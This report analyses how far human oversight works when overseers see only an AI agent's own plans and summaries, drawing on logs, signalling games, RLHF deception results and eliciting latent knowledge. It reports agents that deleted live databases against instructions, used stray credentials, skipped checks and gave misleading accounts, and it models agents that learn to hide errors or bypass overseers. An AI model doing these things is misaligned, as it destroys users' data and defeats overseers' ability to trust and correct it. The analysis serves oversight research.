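# What human oversight can assure when the overseer sees only an AI agent's own summary of its plans

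## What an overseer of an AI agent can see

Human oversight of AI agents means giving a person the power to approve, correct or stop an AI system that acts on its own. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that works with tools such as web browsers, runs in a loop to make successive decisions, and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. The OECD similarly defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. An agent can book a flight, edit a file or send a payment, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions.

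An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are machine-readable requests to run a named operation. Each call carries parameters, which are named values such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. The model usually picks both the operation and the values. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled". It adds that a human should always be able to deny a call.

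The overseer is whoever holds that power, either a person or a second system acting for a person. Many overseers read very little of what the agent does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes the ordinary pattern in software work, in which a developer hands over a task, steps away, comes back to a message the agent wrote about its own work, perhaps glances at the changed code, and moves on. Other overseers read a short plan beforehand and approve it. Either way, the overseer judges an action by reading the agent's description of it, so the review can be no more reliable than that description.

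### One task and the three records it leaves

In an invented example, a company asks its agent to remove customer accounts that nobody uses. The agent writes, "I will clean up stale test accounts." The overseer thinks this is harmless and approves it. The agent then calls an operation named "delete accounts", with parameters that select the live database, filter for "no login for 90 days", and make the deletion permanent. The filter also matches customers who pay annually and log in about once a year. Afterwards the agent writes, "Done. The stale test accounts are gone."

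Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from an internal incident log, in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, built a search pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

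A session like this leaves three records, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich separate them by who writes each.

| Record | Who writes it | When | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent | Before acting | "I will clean up stale test accounts." |
| Action log | The surrounding software | As each call runs | Delete accounts; database: live; filter: no login for 90 days; permanent: yes; result: 1,840 accounts deleted |
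| Self-report | The agent | After acting | "Done. The stale test accounts are gone." |

The software in the middle row, which developers call the scaffold, passes the model's requests to the tools and records each one. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent program named OpenClaw, reports that each request produces a pair of entries. The first contains the tool's name, an identifier and the parameters. The second contains the same identifier, the output, a timestamp and an error flag. An investigator can use these pairs to build a timeline of what the agent did before asking why it did it.

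The log is independent of the agent in a limited sense. The agent influenced what the log contains by choosing the parameters, but it did not write the entry. If the agent had sent the same call to a test database instead, the log would be different, but the plan and the self-report could be word for word the same. An overseer who had only those two sentences could not then tell the harmless session from the disaster.

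This independence is not guaranteed, because the record is a file and an agent with broad access to a machine may be able to alter it. The OpenClaw study treats calls that appear in other logs but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But even in a complete log, a record that an agent called a service does not show who authorised the call or whether somebody independently checked the result. In the invented case, the log records the deletion but not that the overseer thought they were agreeing to something else.

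The log is also written only as the agent acts, so an overseer who has to decide beforehand must rely on the stated plan and, if the software holds the call back and displays it, the call's exact parameters.

### How much a reassuring summary is worth

Assurance means how far a review lowers the probability that an approved action is harmful or unwanted. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this a matter of arithmetic. Let H stand for "the plan is harmful" and R for "the agent's summary is reassuring", and suppose that the overseer approves exactly when R holds. Then:

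P(H given R) = P(R given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(R given H) × P(H) + P(R given not H) × P(not H)]

The same rule is easier to read in odds:

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × [P(R given H) ÷ P(R given not H)]

Reviewing a summary changes the odds that a plan is harmful only through the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which harmful plans come with reassuring summaries divided by the rate at which harmless plans do. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a reassuring summary leaves the odds unchanged, however attentively the overseer reads it. A reassuring summary is evidence of safety only if harmful plans produce one less often than harmless plans do. If harmful plans produce one more often, the ratio exceeds 1 and a reassuring summary is a mild reason to worry.

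Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of plans are harmful, and that 80% of harmful plans and 95% of harmless ones come with reassuring summaries. Suppose also that a stricter check, which examines something other than the summary, passes only 10% of harmful plans and, like the summary review, 95% of harmless ones.

| Out of 10,000 plans (invented figures) | Review of the summary | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
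| Harmful plans approved, of 500 | 400 | 50 |
| Harmless plans approved, of 9,500 | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Share of all plans approved | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| Probability that an approved plan is harmful | 4.2% | 0.55% |

Reading summaries reduced the risk from 5% to about 4.2%. The stricter check reduced it to about 0.55%, nearly eight times lower than reading summaries did. The two reviews approved almost the same share of plans, so an overseer can't infer the level of assurance from the approval rate. The summary review would also seem diligent to the person doing it, because they would reject 575 plans, but 475 of those would have been fine.

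The 80% in this example is an average over very different cases. It could, for example, come from two equally common kinds of harmful plan. In the first, the fault shows in the text fairly often, so only 65% of summaries reassure the overseer. In the second, the fault leaves no trace in the text, so 95% do. For the second kind, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the overseer learns nothing about the danger from reading the summaries.

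### Four ways a summary fails

The most ordinary way for a summary to fail is by omission. "I will clean up stale test accounts" leaves out which database the call will reach and that the deletion cannot be undone. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies consequential decisions that coding agents make and users never see. In one of its illustrations, an agent tidies up a session in a way that risks deleting saved data the user required it to keep. In another, the agent switches a scoring rule from exact match to similarity of meaning, which changes what the score measures. In one of Anthropic's incident examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, took the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it. "I am cancelling your job" would have been a natural summary whichever job the agent had picked.

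Every agent has to leave something out of its summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that self-reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and they note that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. But longer summaries can make important items easier to miss. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that runs a user's social media accounts and notifies the user of every draft and schedule change. The user receives dozens of updates and misses the important one, a notice that the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

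A summary can also be wrong even when nothing in it is meant to mislead. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy where developers can try changes safely, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete cloud storage that belonged to the live database. A single call removed the database and its backups. The hosting company later said that it had restored the data. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly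 asked for them.

If an overseer had asked for a one-line plan just before that call, the agent would presumably have described a small repair in the test environment, since it later wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". Anthropic includes this pattern, in which an agent treats a shared resource as belonging to a test, under "honest mistakes" in its list of reasons why agents do dangerous things. Summaries help an overseer least in these cases, because an agent working from a false assumption writes what it would have written if the assumption were true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. More candour would not help, because the agent does not yet know that its assumption is false.

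An agent may also change course after the overseer approves its plan. In the account-deletion case, the agent might really have intended to use the test database, then tried the live one when the test database refused the connection. The plan would have been accurate when the overseer approved it. Anthropic's log has several similar incidents. One agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another saw a deployment fail a preliminary check and retried with an option that skips the check. Each was still pursuing the task the user had set, which makes the departure hard to notice. The agent's report afterwards may not reveal it either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report leaned towards that plan. They say that this does not show intent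 and might come from a habit of summarising around the plan.

Misrepresentation is the only one of the four that requires intent, and only in a thin sense. For example, the agent has the information that its call will delete paying customers, but it writes "test accounts" because an accurate description would lose it the approval. The intent can also come from an outsider. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and the agent then works for the attacker while appearing to work for the user. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. It had tuned its safeguard to mistakes and overeager behaviour (initiative beyond what the user would approve) because it had specific examples of those. This is a vendor's statement about its own product at one point in time,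 and the field is changing quickly. Still, the PocketOS deletion can be explained without a hidden motive.

An overseer who sees only an agent's text often cannot tell whether a false statement was made up or came from ignorance. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and the answer was consistent with both explanations.

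Asking the agent to explain itself produces another self-report. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated. These apparent confessions are weak evidence of what caused the deletions because, as Live Science notes, the system generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. A reviewer who can see the action can refuse it without knowing why the agent attempted it. Anthropic draws the same conclusion for every cause on its list, and its automated reviewer does not read the agent's prose, so that it judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said".

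### What a stated plan is still good for

Stated plans can still be useful. Bansal and colleagues argue that a person and an agent need common ground about the goal, and that discussing intentions lets the person correct misconceptions before the agent does something irrevocable. Their example is an agent that plans a business trip as though it were a holiday, booking scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting venue, and guided tours. The person who requested the trip would catch the error by reading the itinerary in advance, because the misunderstanding is visible in the text and they know what they wanted. With misunderstandings like this, a bad plan is less likely than a good one to produce a reassuring summary.

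Usage data from Anthropic also indicate that people read an agent's plans and push back on them, which is what correcting a goal requires. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The comparison is rough because most permission requests probably concern safe, routine commands, and users may reject a plan merely because it isn't to their taste. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check.

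The overseer could have caught a mismatch even in the account-deletion plan, because the company had asked about customer accounts and the agent wrote about test accounts. The overseer could then have asked which accounts the agent meant and settled what "unused" means for a customer who logs in once a year. But they would have had to look at the call to find out which database the agent was about to act on.

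## Why unverifiable messages from an interested agent carry little information

An overseer who cannot see the call has only the agent's word for which database it will reach. How much the overseer can learn from that word depends partly on what the agent gains from approval. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such messages can convey when the two sides want similar but not identical things.

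### A sender who wants a slightly higher number

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, sets out a simple version of the game. A sender learns a number θ, the state, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, and a receiver who has not seen θ then picks an action a, which is also a number. The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it higher by a fixed amount b, the bias, and both sides know b:

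receiver's payoff = −(θ − a)²

sender's payoff = −(θ + b − a)²

The sender could be an agent that knows what share of a budget its task needs and does slightly better with more.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes whatever number the sender reports. A sender who sees 0.4 will report 0.5 and get the action it wants. A receiver who knows b expects this and subtracts 0.1, so the sender adds another 0.1, and so on. The receiver therefore can't rely on exact reports, but a vague report can still be credible.

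Let the sender say "low" when θ is below some boundary t and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best reply to each message is the midpoint of the interval, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". For the arrangement to be an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, a sender exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred action, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two replies:

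t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either one, so it is indifferent between them. A sender at 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low". It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the only exaggeration available raises the action by 0.5.

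At most two messages are possible at this bias. Wolitzky's indifference condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals would have lengths x, x + 4b and x + 8b, which can add up to 1 only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Two intervals need b below 1/4, so the sender conveys nothing when b is 1/4 or more.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Receiver's mean squared error | Error if the sender simply chose the action |
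|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

These are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

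Even so, cheap talk helps the receiver here. At b = 0.1, a choice between two words cuts the receiver's error from 0.083 to 0.031. The last column implies that a receiver who could commit to letting the sender decide would do better still. When the bias is small and known, and the loss grows smoothly with the error, a sceptical review can therefore be worse than no review. This offers little reassurance when an agent might delete the wrong database, because the possible error is then neither small nor known in advance.

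### What follows for approving a plan

Many reviews of an agent's plan offer only two actions, approve or reject. If the agent does better with approval whatever its plan is, cheap talk conveys nothing. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case, in which the sender always wants the same one of two actions. If one sentence earned approval and another did not, an agent would write the first whether its plan was harmful or harmless. That sentence would be equally likely under either kind of plan, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1.

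At the other extreme, the sender in the number game reveals the exact state only when its bias b is zero. If the state can take only a few values, the sender can be fully honest even with a small bias, because it cannot shade its report by a small amount. With four possible states spaced 1/4 apart, full honesty is possible with a bias of up to 1/8. Wolitzky shows that it fails at 3/16, because a sender whose true state is 0 misses its preferred action by 3/16 if it tells the truth but by only 1/16 if it claims the state is 1/4.

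The overseer needs to know roughly how far the agent's interests differ from their own to judge how informative a summary is, and they cannot learn this from the summary itself. An agent with a large bias can write "I only want what you want" as easily as an agent with none, and would gain from doing so. Evidence that the agent shares the overseer's interests has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of what the agent did in earlier sessions.

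An interested sender can sometimes be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, knows what each is worth to a buyer, and cares only about making a sale. The seller cannot credibly say that both are excellent, but it can credibly say which is better, because it does not mind which one the buyer takes. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, an agent that wants a plan approved, and does not mind which, has no reason to lie about which of two plans is safer. However, Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference between the options could determine what the sender says.

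### When the agent can withhold but cannot lie

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, an approach begun separately by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender may stay silent but may not lie. Duke University's teaching slides (2025) suggest that assuming nobody lies may suit formal filings about company events, which are somewhat verifiable, but may not suit managers' earnings forecasts, because legal protection can keep the cost of lying in them low. For an AI agent, a copy of the exact tool call is verifiable if the surrounding software produced it, but the phrase "stale test accounts" is not.

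The outcome changes completely if the agent can prove its claims, even when it always wants the overseer to think as well of it as possible. Suppose every plan has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The agent can prove its plan's score, and the overseer knows this. The overseer can then reason as follows.

| Scores that might stay silent | What silence suggests on average | Who would rather show the score |
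|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 only | 1 | Nobody gains |

An agent with an above-average score shows it. This lowers the average score of the agents that stay silent, so the next-best agent has a reason to show its score too. This continues until silence can only mean a score of 1. The overseer learns everything, although the agent would have preferred to hide most of it.

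The argument depends on the overseer knowing that the agent had proof it could show. Suppose instead that half of all agents have no proof, for innocent reasons. The silent agents now include these, whose average score is 3, as well as agents with something to hide. The chain stops early, and agents who have proof of a score of 1 or 2 stay silent. The overseer's best estimate of a silent agent's score is about 2.6, so a plan with the worst possible score can pass for a mediocre one.

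Treating an omission as bad news is even less reliable when the overseer does not know that the omitted fact exists. The person approving the account deletion might never have wondered whether it was permanent, so they would not be alarmed that the agent didn't say. In the PocketOS deletion, an overseer would have had to know that an unrelated file contained an access key for live storage before they could find it suspicious that the agent did not mention it. A form that always includes the questions "which database?" and "can this be undone?" partly fixes this, because the overseer can see when an answer is missing, but it does not help with questions that nobody thought to include.

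### How training can supply the bias

These games take the sender's bias as given. For language models, one possible source of bias is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers what they value from their choices, and training pushes the model towards behaviour that scores well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this procedure favours when the people see only part of what happened.

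Let G be the true value of a sequence of events. The human evaluator sees only observations, such as a log, forms a belief about which events lie behind them, and judges by the average value under that belief. Call this perceived value G_obs. If G_obs exceeds G, the evaluator overestimates the sequence by the difference; if it falls short, they underestimate it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Write J for a policy's average true value and J_obs for its average perceived value. When events fix the observations exactly, ordinary RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy:

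- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the average overestimate and also has a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the average underestimate and also has a lower J.

They prove that if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not one RLHF favours, then the favoured policy shows at least one of these faults relative to the optimal one. The reason is short:

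J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

The favoured policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J. This can only happen if its overestimate is larger (deceptive inflation) or its underestimate is smaller (overjustification).

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can add an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator reads the log afterwards. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects with probability p that the agent hid a failed installation, and otherwise assumes that it never tried to install CUDA. The evaluator applies an extra penalty, r, for hiding a failure.

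| After the drivers are in place | True value | Log entry about CUDA | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −4 − r | None | 1 − p(5 + r) |
| Agent stops without trying | 1 | None | 1 − p(5 + r) |

Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever 1 − p(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means whenever p, the evaluator's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). If the evaluator penalises hiding as much as failing (r = 5), training favours concealment whenever p is below one half. If they place no extra penalty on hiding (r = 0), training favours concealment unless they are certain that a silent log conceals a failure.

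Too much suspicion can also make the agent perform worse. If CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, because trying is worth −1 on average and stopping is worth 1. But a very suspicious evaluator gives a lower rating to a log that shows no attempt to install CUDA, so training favours an agent that tries anyway and displays its failures. This is called overjustification, because the agent sacrifices performance to show the evaluator what it did.

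Lang and colleagues also tested whether the training program could correct for what the evaluator does not see. They used a simulated evaluator and gave the program an exact model of its beliefs, which would be much harder to specify for a real evaluator. In four small test cases where ordinary RLHF picked the wrong policy, the corrected version picked the right one in three. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error-hiding is switched on, so the evaluator's choices never showed that the difference would matter to them.

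In this analysis, the agent need not intend to deceive, since concealment scores better. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that tell the human the results of their actions, such as a system that manages someone's money and assures them it is growing. In their CUDA example, the agent can suppress a line of the log but cannot write "CUDA installed successfully". An agent that writes its own summary can make such a claim, so the setting of this report seems harder than theirs. They mention that the human could ask the agent what it observed, but this would help only if developers could train a model to answer truthfully.

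### Shared interests and a narrow channel

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that even an agent with no bias might not always let the overseer decide. In their game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff. The assistant can act at once, wait for the person to allow or stop the action, or switch itself off. In the original off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the person knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant can always wait without loss. Garber and colleagues let each side know something the other does not.

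In their example, the person wants some files deleted. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

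If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the code type. They refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the overall average is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant therefore bypasses the person on legacy code even though they have the same goals.

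If the assistant can first tell the person which type of code it has, the person can allow just the two good combinations. The average rises to 2, and the assistant waits every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the assistant can communicate its entire observation, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. A summary leaves out most of what the agent did, so it falls far short of communicating the entire observation.

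Giving the person more information, but still not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. When the person can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by always waiting, for an average payoff of 1. When the person can see the full version number, the assistant does best by running type A at once and waiting only with type B, for an average of 4/3. The person can then infer from a request for permission that the code is type B, and can use this along with the version number. If the assistant asked every time, the request would carry no information. Garber and colleagues show that giving the assistant a larger but still limited set of messages can have the same effect.

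When both sides play optimally, more information never lowers their shared payoff, so less deference is not a loss as the game measures it. It is a loss if the payoff leaves out something the person cares about. Garber and colleagues think such omissions are likely because payoff functions cannot express every human preference. They also show that extra information can do harm when the person infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. An overseer clicking through permission requests may well be in that position. It is not known how often these situations arise in practice.

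### How far these games describe language models

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows the state exactly, has fixed preferences and chooses its message to serve them. A language model may have none of these properties. The Replit agent that was wrong about the rollback may not have known the truth, and establishing that an agent shares the overseer's interests does not protect against such errors. In this respect, the cheap-talk result overstates the reliability of self-reports.

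The game may be too pessimistic about language models. Its sender always sends whatever message serves it best, whereas a language model could have picked up a habit of reporting accurately even where a false report would score better. But the overseer could not tell from a summary whether training had produced that habit.

Crawford and Sobel's model also idealises the receiver, who knows the sender's bias, b, and interprets each message correctly in light of it. An overseer of a coding agent has no figure for b, and any bias might differ between tasks or model versions. Exact results such as the 0.3 boundary therefore have no direct counterpart in practice. The argument about approval depends only on harmful and harmless plans producing the same sentence, whether from strategy, training or ignorance.

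The analysis by Lang and colleagues fits most closely because it requires only that training reward how things look. It describes where such training ends up given unlimited data and an evaluator who calculates expected values, neither of which real training has. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues as evidence that RLHF produces this kind of deceptive behaviour when evaluators have partial information or limited time.

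The direction of an agent's errors is a partial test of whether it is merely careless. A careless agent should sometimes report finished work as unfinished, or describe a safe action as dangerous. If its errors mostly make it look good, something is biasing them in that direction, though the bias would not show whether the agent had any aim of its own.

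## The informed oversight problem and eliciting latent knowledge

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, asked what a more capable overseer would still need to know to keep an agent from merely learning to look good. He called this the informed oversight problem. The overseer gives each of the agent's actions a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. This trains the agent well only if the reward estimates the action's true value as accurately as the agent itself could.

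Write U(y) for the true value of an action y, and B(y) for the reward the overseer gives it. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, requires B(y) to be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent must not be able to predict which way the overseer will err:

average of [U(y) − B(y)], given everything the agent knows = 0, for every action y

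The overseer can still make mistakes under this condition, as long as the agent cannot predict them. If the agent can predict them, training favours the actions that the overseer overrates, such as hiding a failed installation in the CUDA example.

### The plagiarised painting

Christiano's example is an agent that should produce original art. The overseer may be unable to judge a painting without knowing how the agent produced it, especially which other works it drew on.

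Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can paint an original that looks like a 6 or copy a forgotten picture that looks like a 9. A copy is worth nothing to the overseer. The overseer knows that one painting in twenty is a copy but can't tell which, so it takes 5% off every rating. The original then earns 5.7 and the copy earns 8.55. The overseer's ratings may be right on average, but the agent knows which kind of painting it made and can foresee the error in each case. A larger discount doesn't help, because it applies to both paintings. At 50% the original earns 3 and the copy 4.5, and at 100% neither earns anything.

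The overseer can fail in this way even if it is smarter than the agent. In one of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants a partial Sudoku solution that can be extended to a full one. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few of the numbers. The overseer can find solutions of its own, but most don't match the agent's numbers, so it still doesn't know whether those numbers belong to a solution.

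Another example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to reverse. The overseer wants strings that were not made by running the function on an input starting with 111. An agent can cheat by running the function on such an input and handing over the output, which looks random. If the rest of the input is 100 random binary digits, the overseer would have to try about 10^30 candidates to detect this. The agent knows how it made the string, but the overseer would not learn this just by being cleverer.

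A comment on Arbital's page points out a difference between these cases. The Sudoku agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the solution, so the overseer can reward the agent for justified answers. When the worry is a hidden flaw, such as a secret message inside a picture, a short proof can show that the flaw exists but not that it is absent. An honest agent then cannot prove that its work is clean, and a dishonest one has no reason to reveal the flaw. Realistic tasks mix the two cases. For example, an agent that wants to delete accounts can prove which database its call will reach, but it has no equally short proof that nobody will miss the accounts.

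### Showing the overseer how the agent worked

An overseer who lacks facts about how an agent produced its work could watch the agent working. An agent that consults a collection of pictures while it paints leaves a record of which ones it opened, much as an action log shows which files a coding agent read. But the agent may have memorised a picture during training. The copy would then exist only in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques to extract it. Arbital similarly objects that the remedy works only for an overseer who understands something about how the agent's mind is built.

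The overseer may also see everything and still not understand it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams data from its camera and its LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to a person. The person receives every LiDAR point but cannot interpret the points, while the drone uses them to work out the size and shape of what is in front of it. As a result, the drone detects an obstacle that the person misses, even though both have the same data. To fix this, the overseer would have to learn which facts the drone had extracted, but would not have to follow its whole computation.

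### Paying for explanations

The agent might do this work itself if the overseer paid for it. Christiano raised the possibility of training the agent to produce an action and an explanation together, and of rewarding the sum of two scores:

reward = rating of the action + w × how informative the explanation is

Here w is a weight the overseer chooses. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that the two terms can conflict. When a good explanation would lower the action's rating, the agent will tend either to choose actions it can explain well, whether or not they are good, or to choose actions that seem good and withhold the explanation. The painting example illustrates both tendencies, again with invented scores.

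| What the agent does | Rating | Explanation score | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 2.5 | Total, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paints an original and explains it | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Copies and says nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies and admits it | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

When the weight is below 2.25, the agent does best by copying a picture and not confessing. Above that, it does best by copying a picture so that it has something to confess. Making an original picture is never its best option. With other scores, there would be a range of weights where the original is best, but to find that range the overseer would need to know how much the agent has to hide.

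Saunders proposes an overseer that learns from the agent's explanations. The overseer rates each action before reading the agent's explanation of it, but uses all earlier explanations to do so. It then rewards the explanation only for information that is new to it. When the agent first finds a deceptive trick, it does best to use the trick and explain it, which earns full marks for both. If it tries the trick again, the overseer recognises it and marks the action down. Each action counts as a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by performing badly now to score better later.

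For this to work, an explanation has to help the overseer recognize a whole class of actions. The agent would need to say "I can reproduce pictures I saw in training, and here is how to test for it," not just "I copied this picture," so that the overseer can detect other copies. Saunders accepts that this makes training harder, because the agent earns the reward for each kind of explanation only once. He also expects a period when the agent can perform a trick but cannot yet explain it well, and the overseer would have no sign of trouble. The proposal also tolerates the first use of each trick. That may be acceptable in a practice environment, but on a live system the first use could permanently delete data.

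### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* also considers an overseer that only rarely catches bad behaviour. If the overseer has any chance of detecting a forbidden action, it can set the penalty in inverse proportion to that chance, so that the action loses the agent reward on average. Saunders borrows this principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

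His example is an agent that writes critical essays from a library too large for the overseer to read. Suppose that the library has 10,000 books and that the overseer compares each essay with 100 of them, chosen at random. If the agent copies from one book, the overseer catches it 1% of the time. Suppose also that copying gains the agent 10 compared with honest work, and that the penalty replaces this gain when the overseer catches it. The average payoff from copying is then:

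0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × penalty

This is negative only if the penalty is above 990. (If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, the threshold is 1,000.)

If the agent copies from a book that is not in the library, the chance of detection is zero, so the average payoff is 10 whatever the penalty. A detector that never fires on some class of action gives no protection against that class, and heavy penalties for other actions would push the agent towards it. Saunders's guarantee explicitly assumes that the things the overseer might check always include at least one that would expose the concealment. An overseer can see what that assumption means for the library, but for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, somebody would have to list every place where evidence of a bad action could turn up.

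He also assumes that the agent understands the reward rule. An agent that learns only from experience has to be penalized before it can learn to avoid the penalty. With detection at 1%, it could copy 100 essays and have a 37% chance of never being caught. With a penalty of 2,000, copying has an average payoff of about −10, but payoffs vary so widely that the average over 400 essays has a standard error of about 10. If the overseer catches one case in a million, the agent would need around a million attempts to be penalized once.

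Large penalties also distort the behaviour of an agent that is unsure whether it is breaking the rule. Saunders imagines an agent choosing between writing an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that the agent might echo several by accident, so it picks the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. The agent also benefits from choosing actions whose faults, if any, are harder to find. An overseer that knew the exact chance of detection for every action could correct for this. Saunders concedes that this probability is not easy to derive and suggests using a lower-bound estimate, which would keep the deterrent but only partly reduce the agent's excess caution.

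### The vault and the tampered camera

All these remedies try to give the agent the right incentives even though the overseer can't see everything. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask instead whether developers can train a model to answer questions truthfully about what the overseer can't see. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts too complicated for people to operate.

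An AI operates the vault in two steps. A predictor takes the camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. This works until the search finds a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show an old picture. The predicted video for that sequence looks perfect, so the search does not favor a sequence that keeps the diamond safe.

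The predictor predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the tampering. It could hardly do this without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it contains the knowledge that the diamond is gone. A truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for people to reject the plan, even if they did not understand it.

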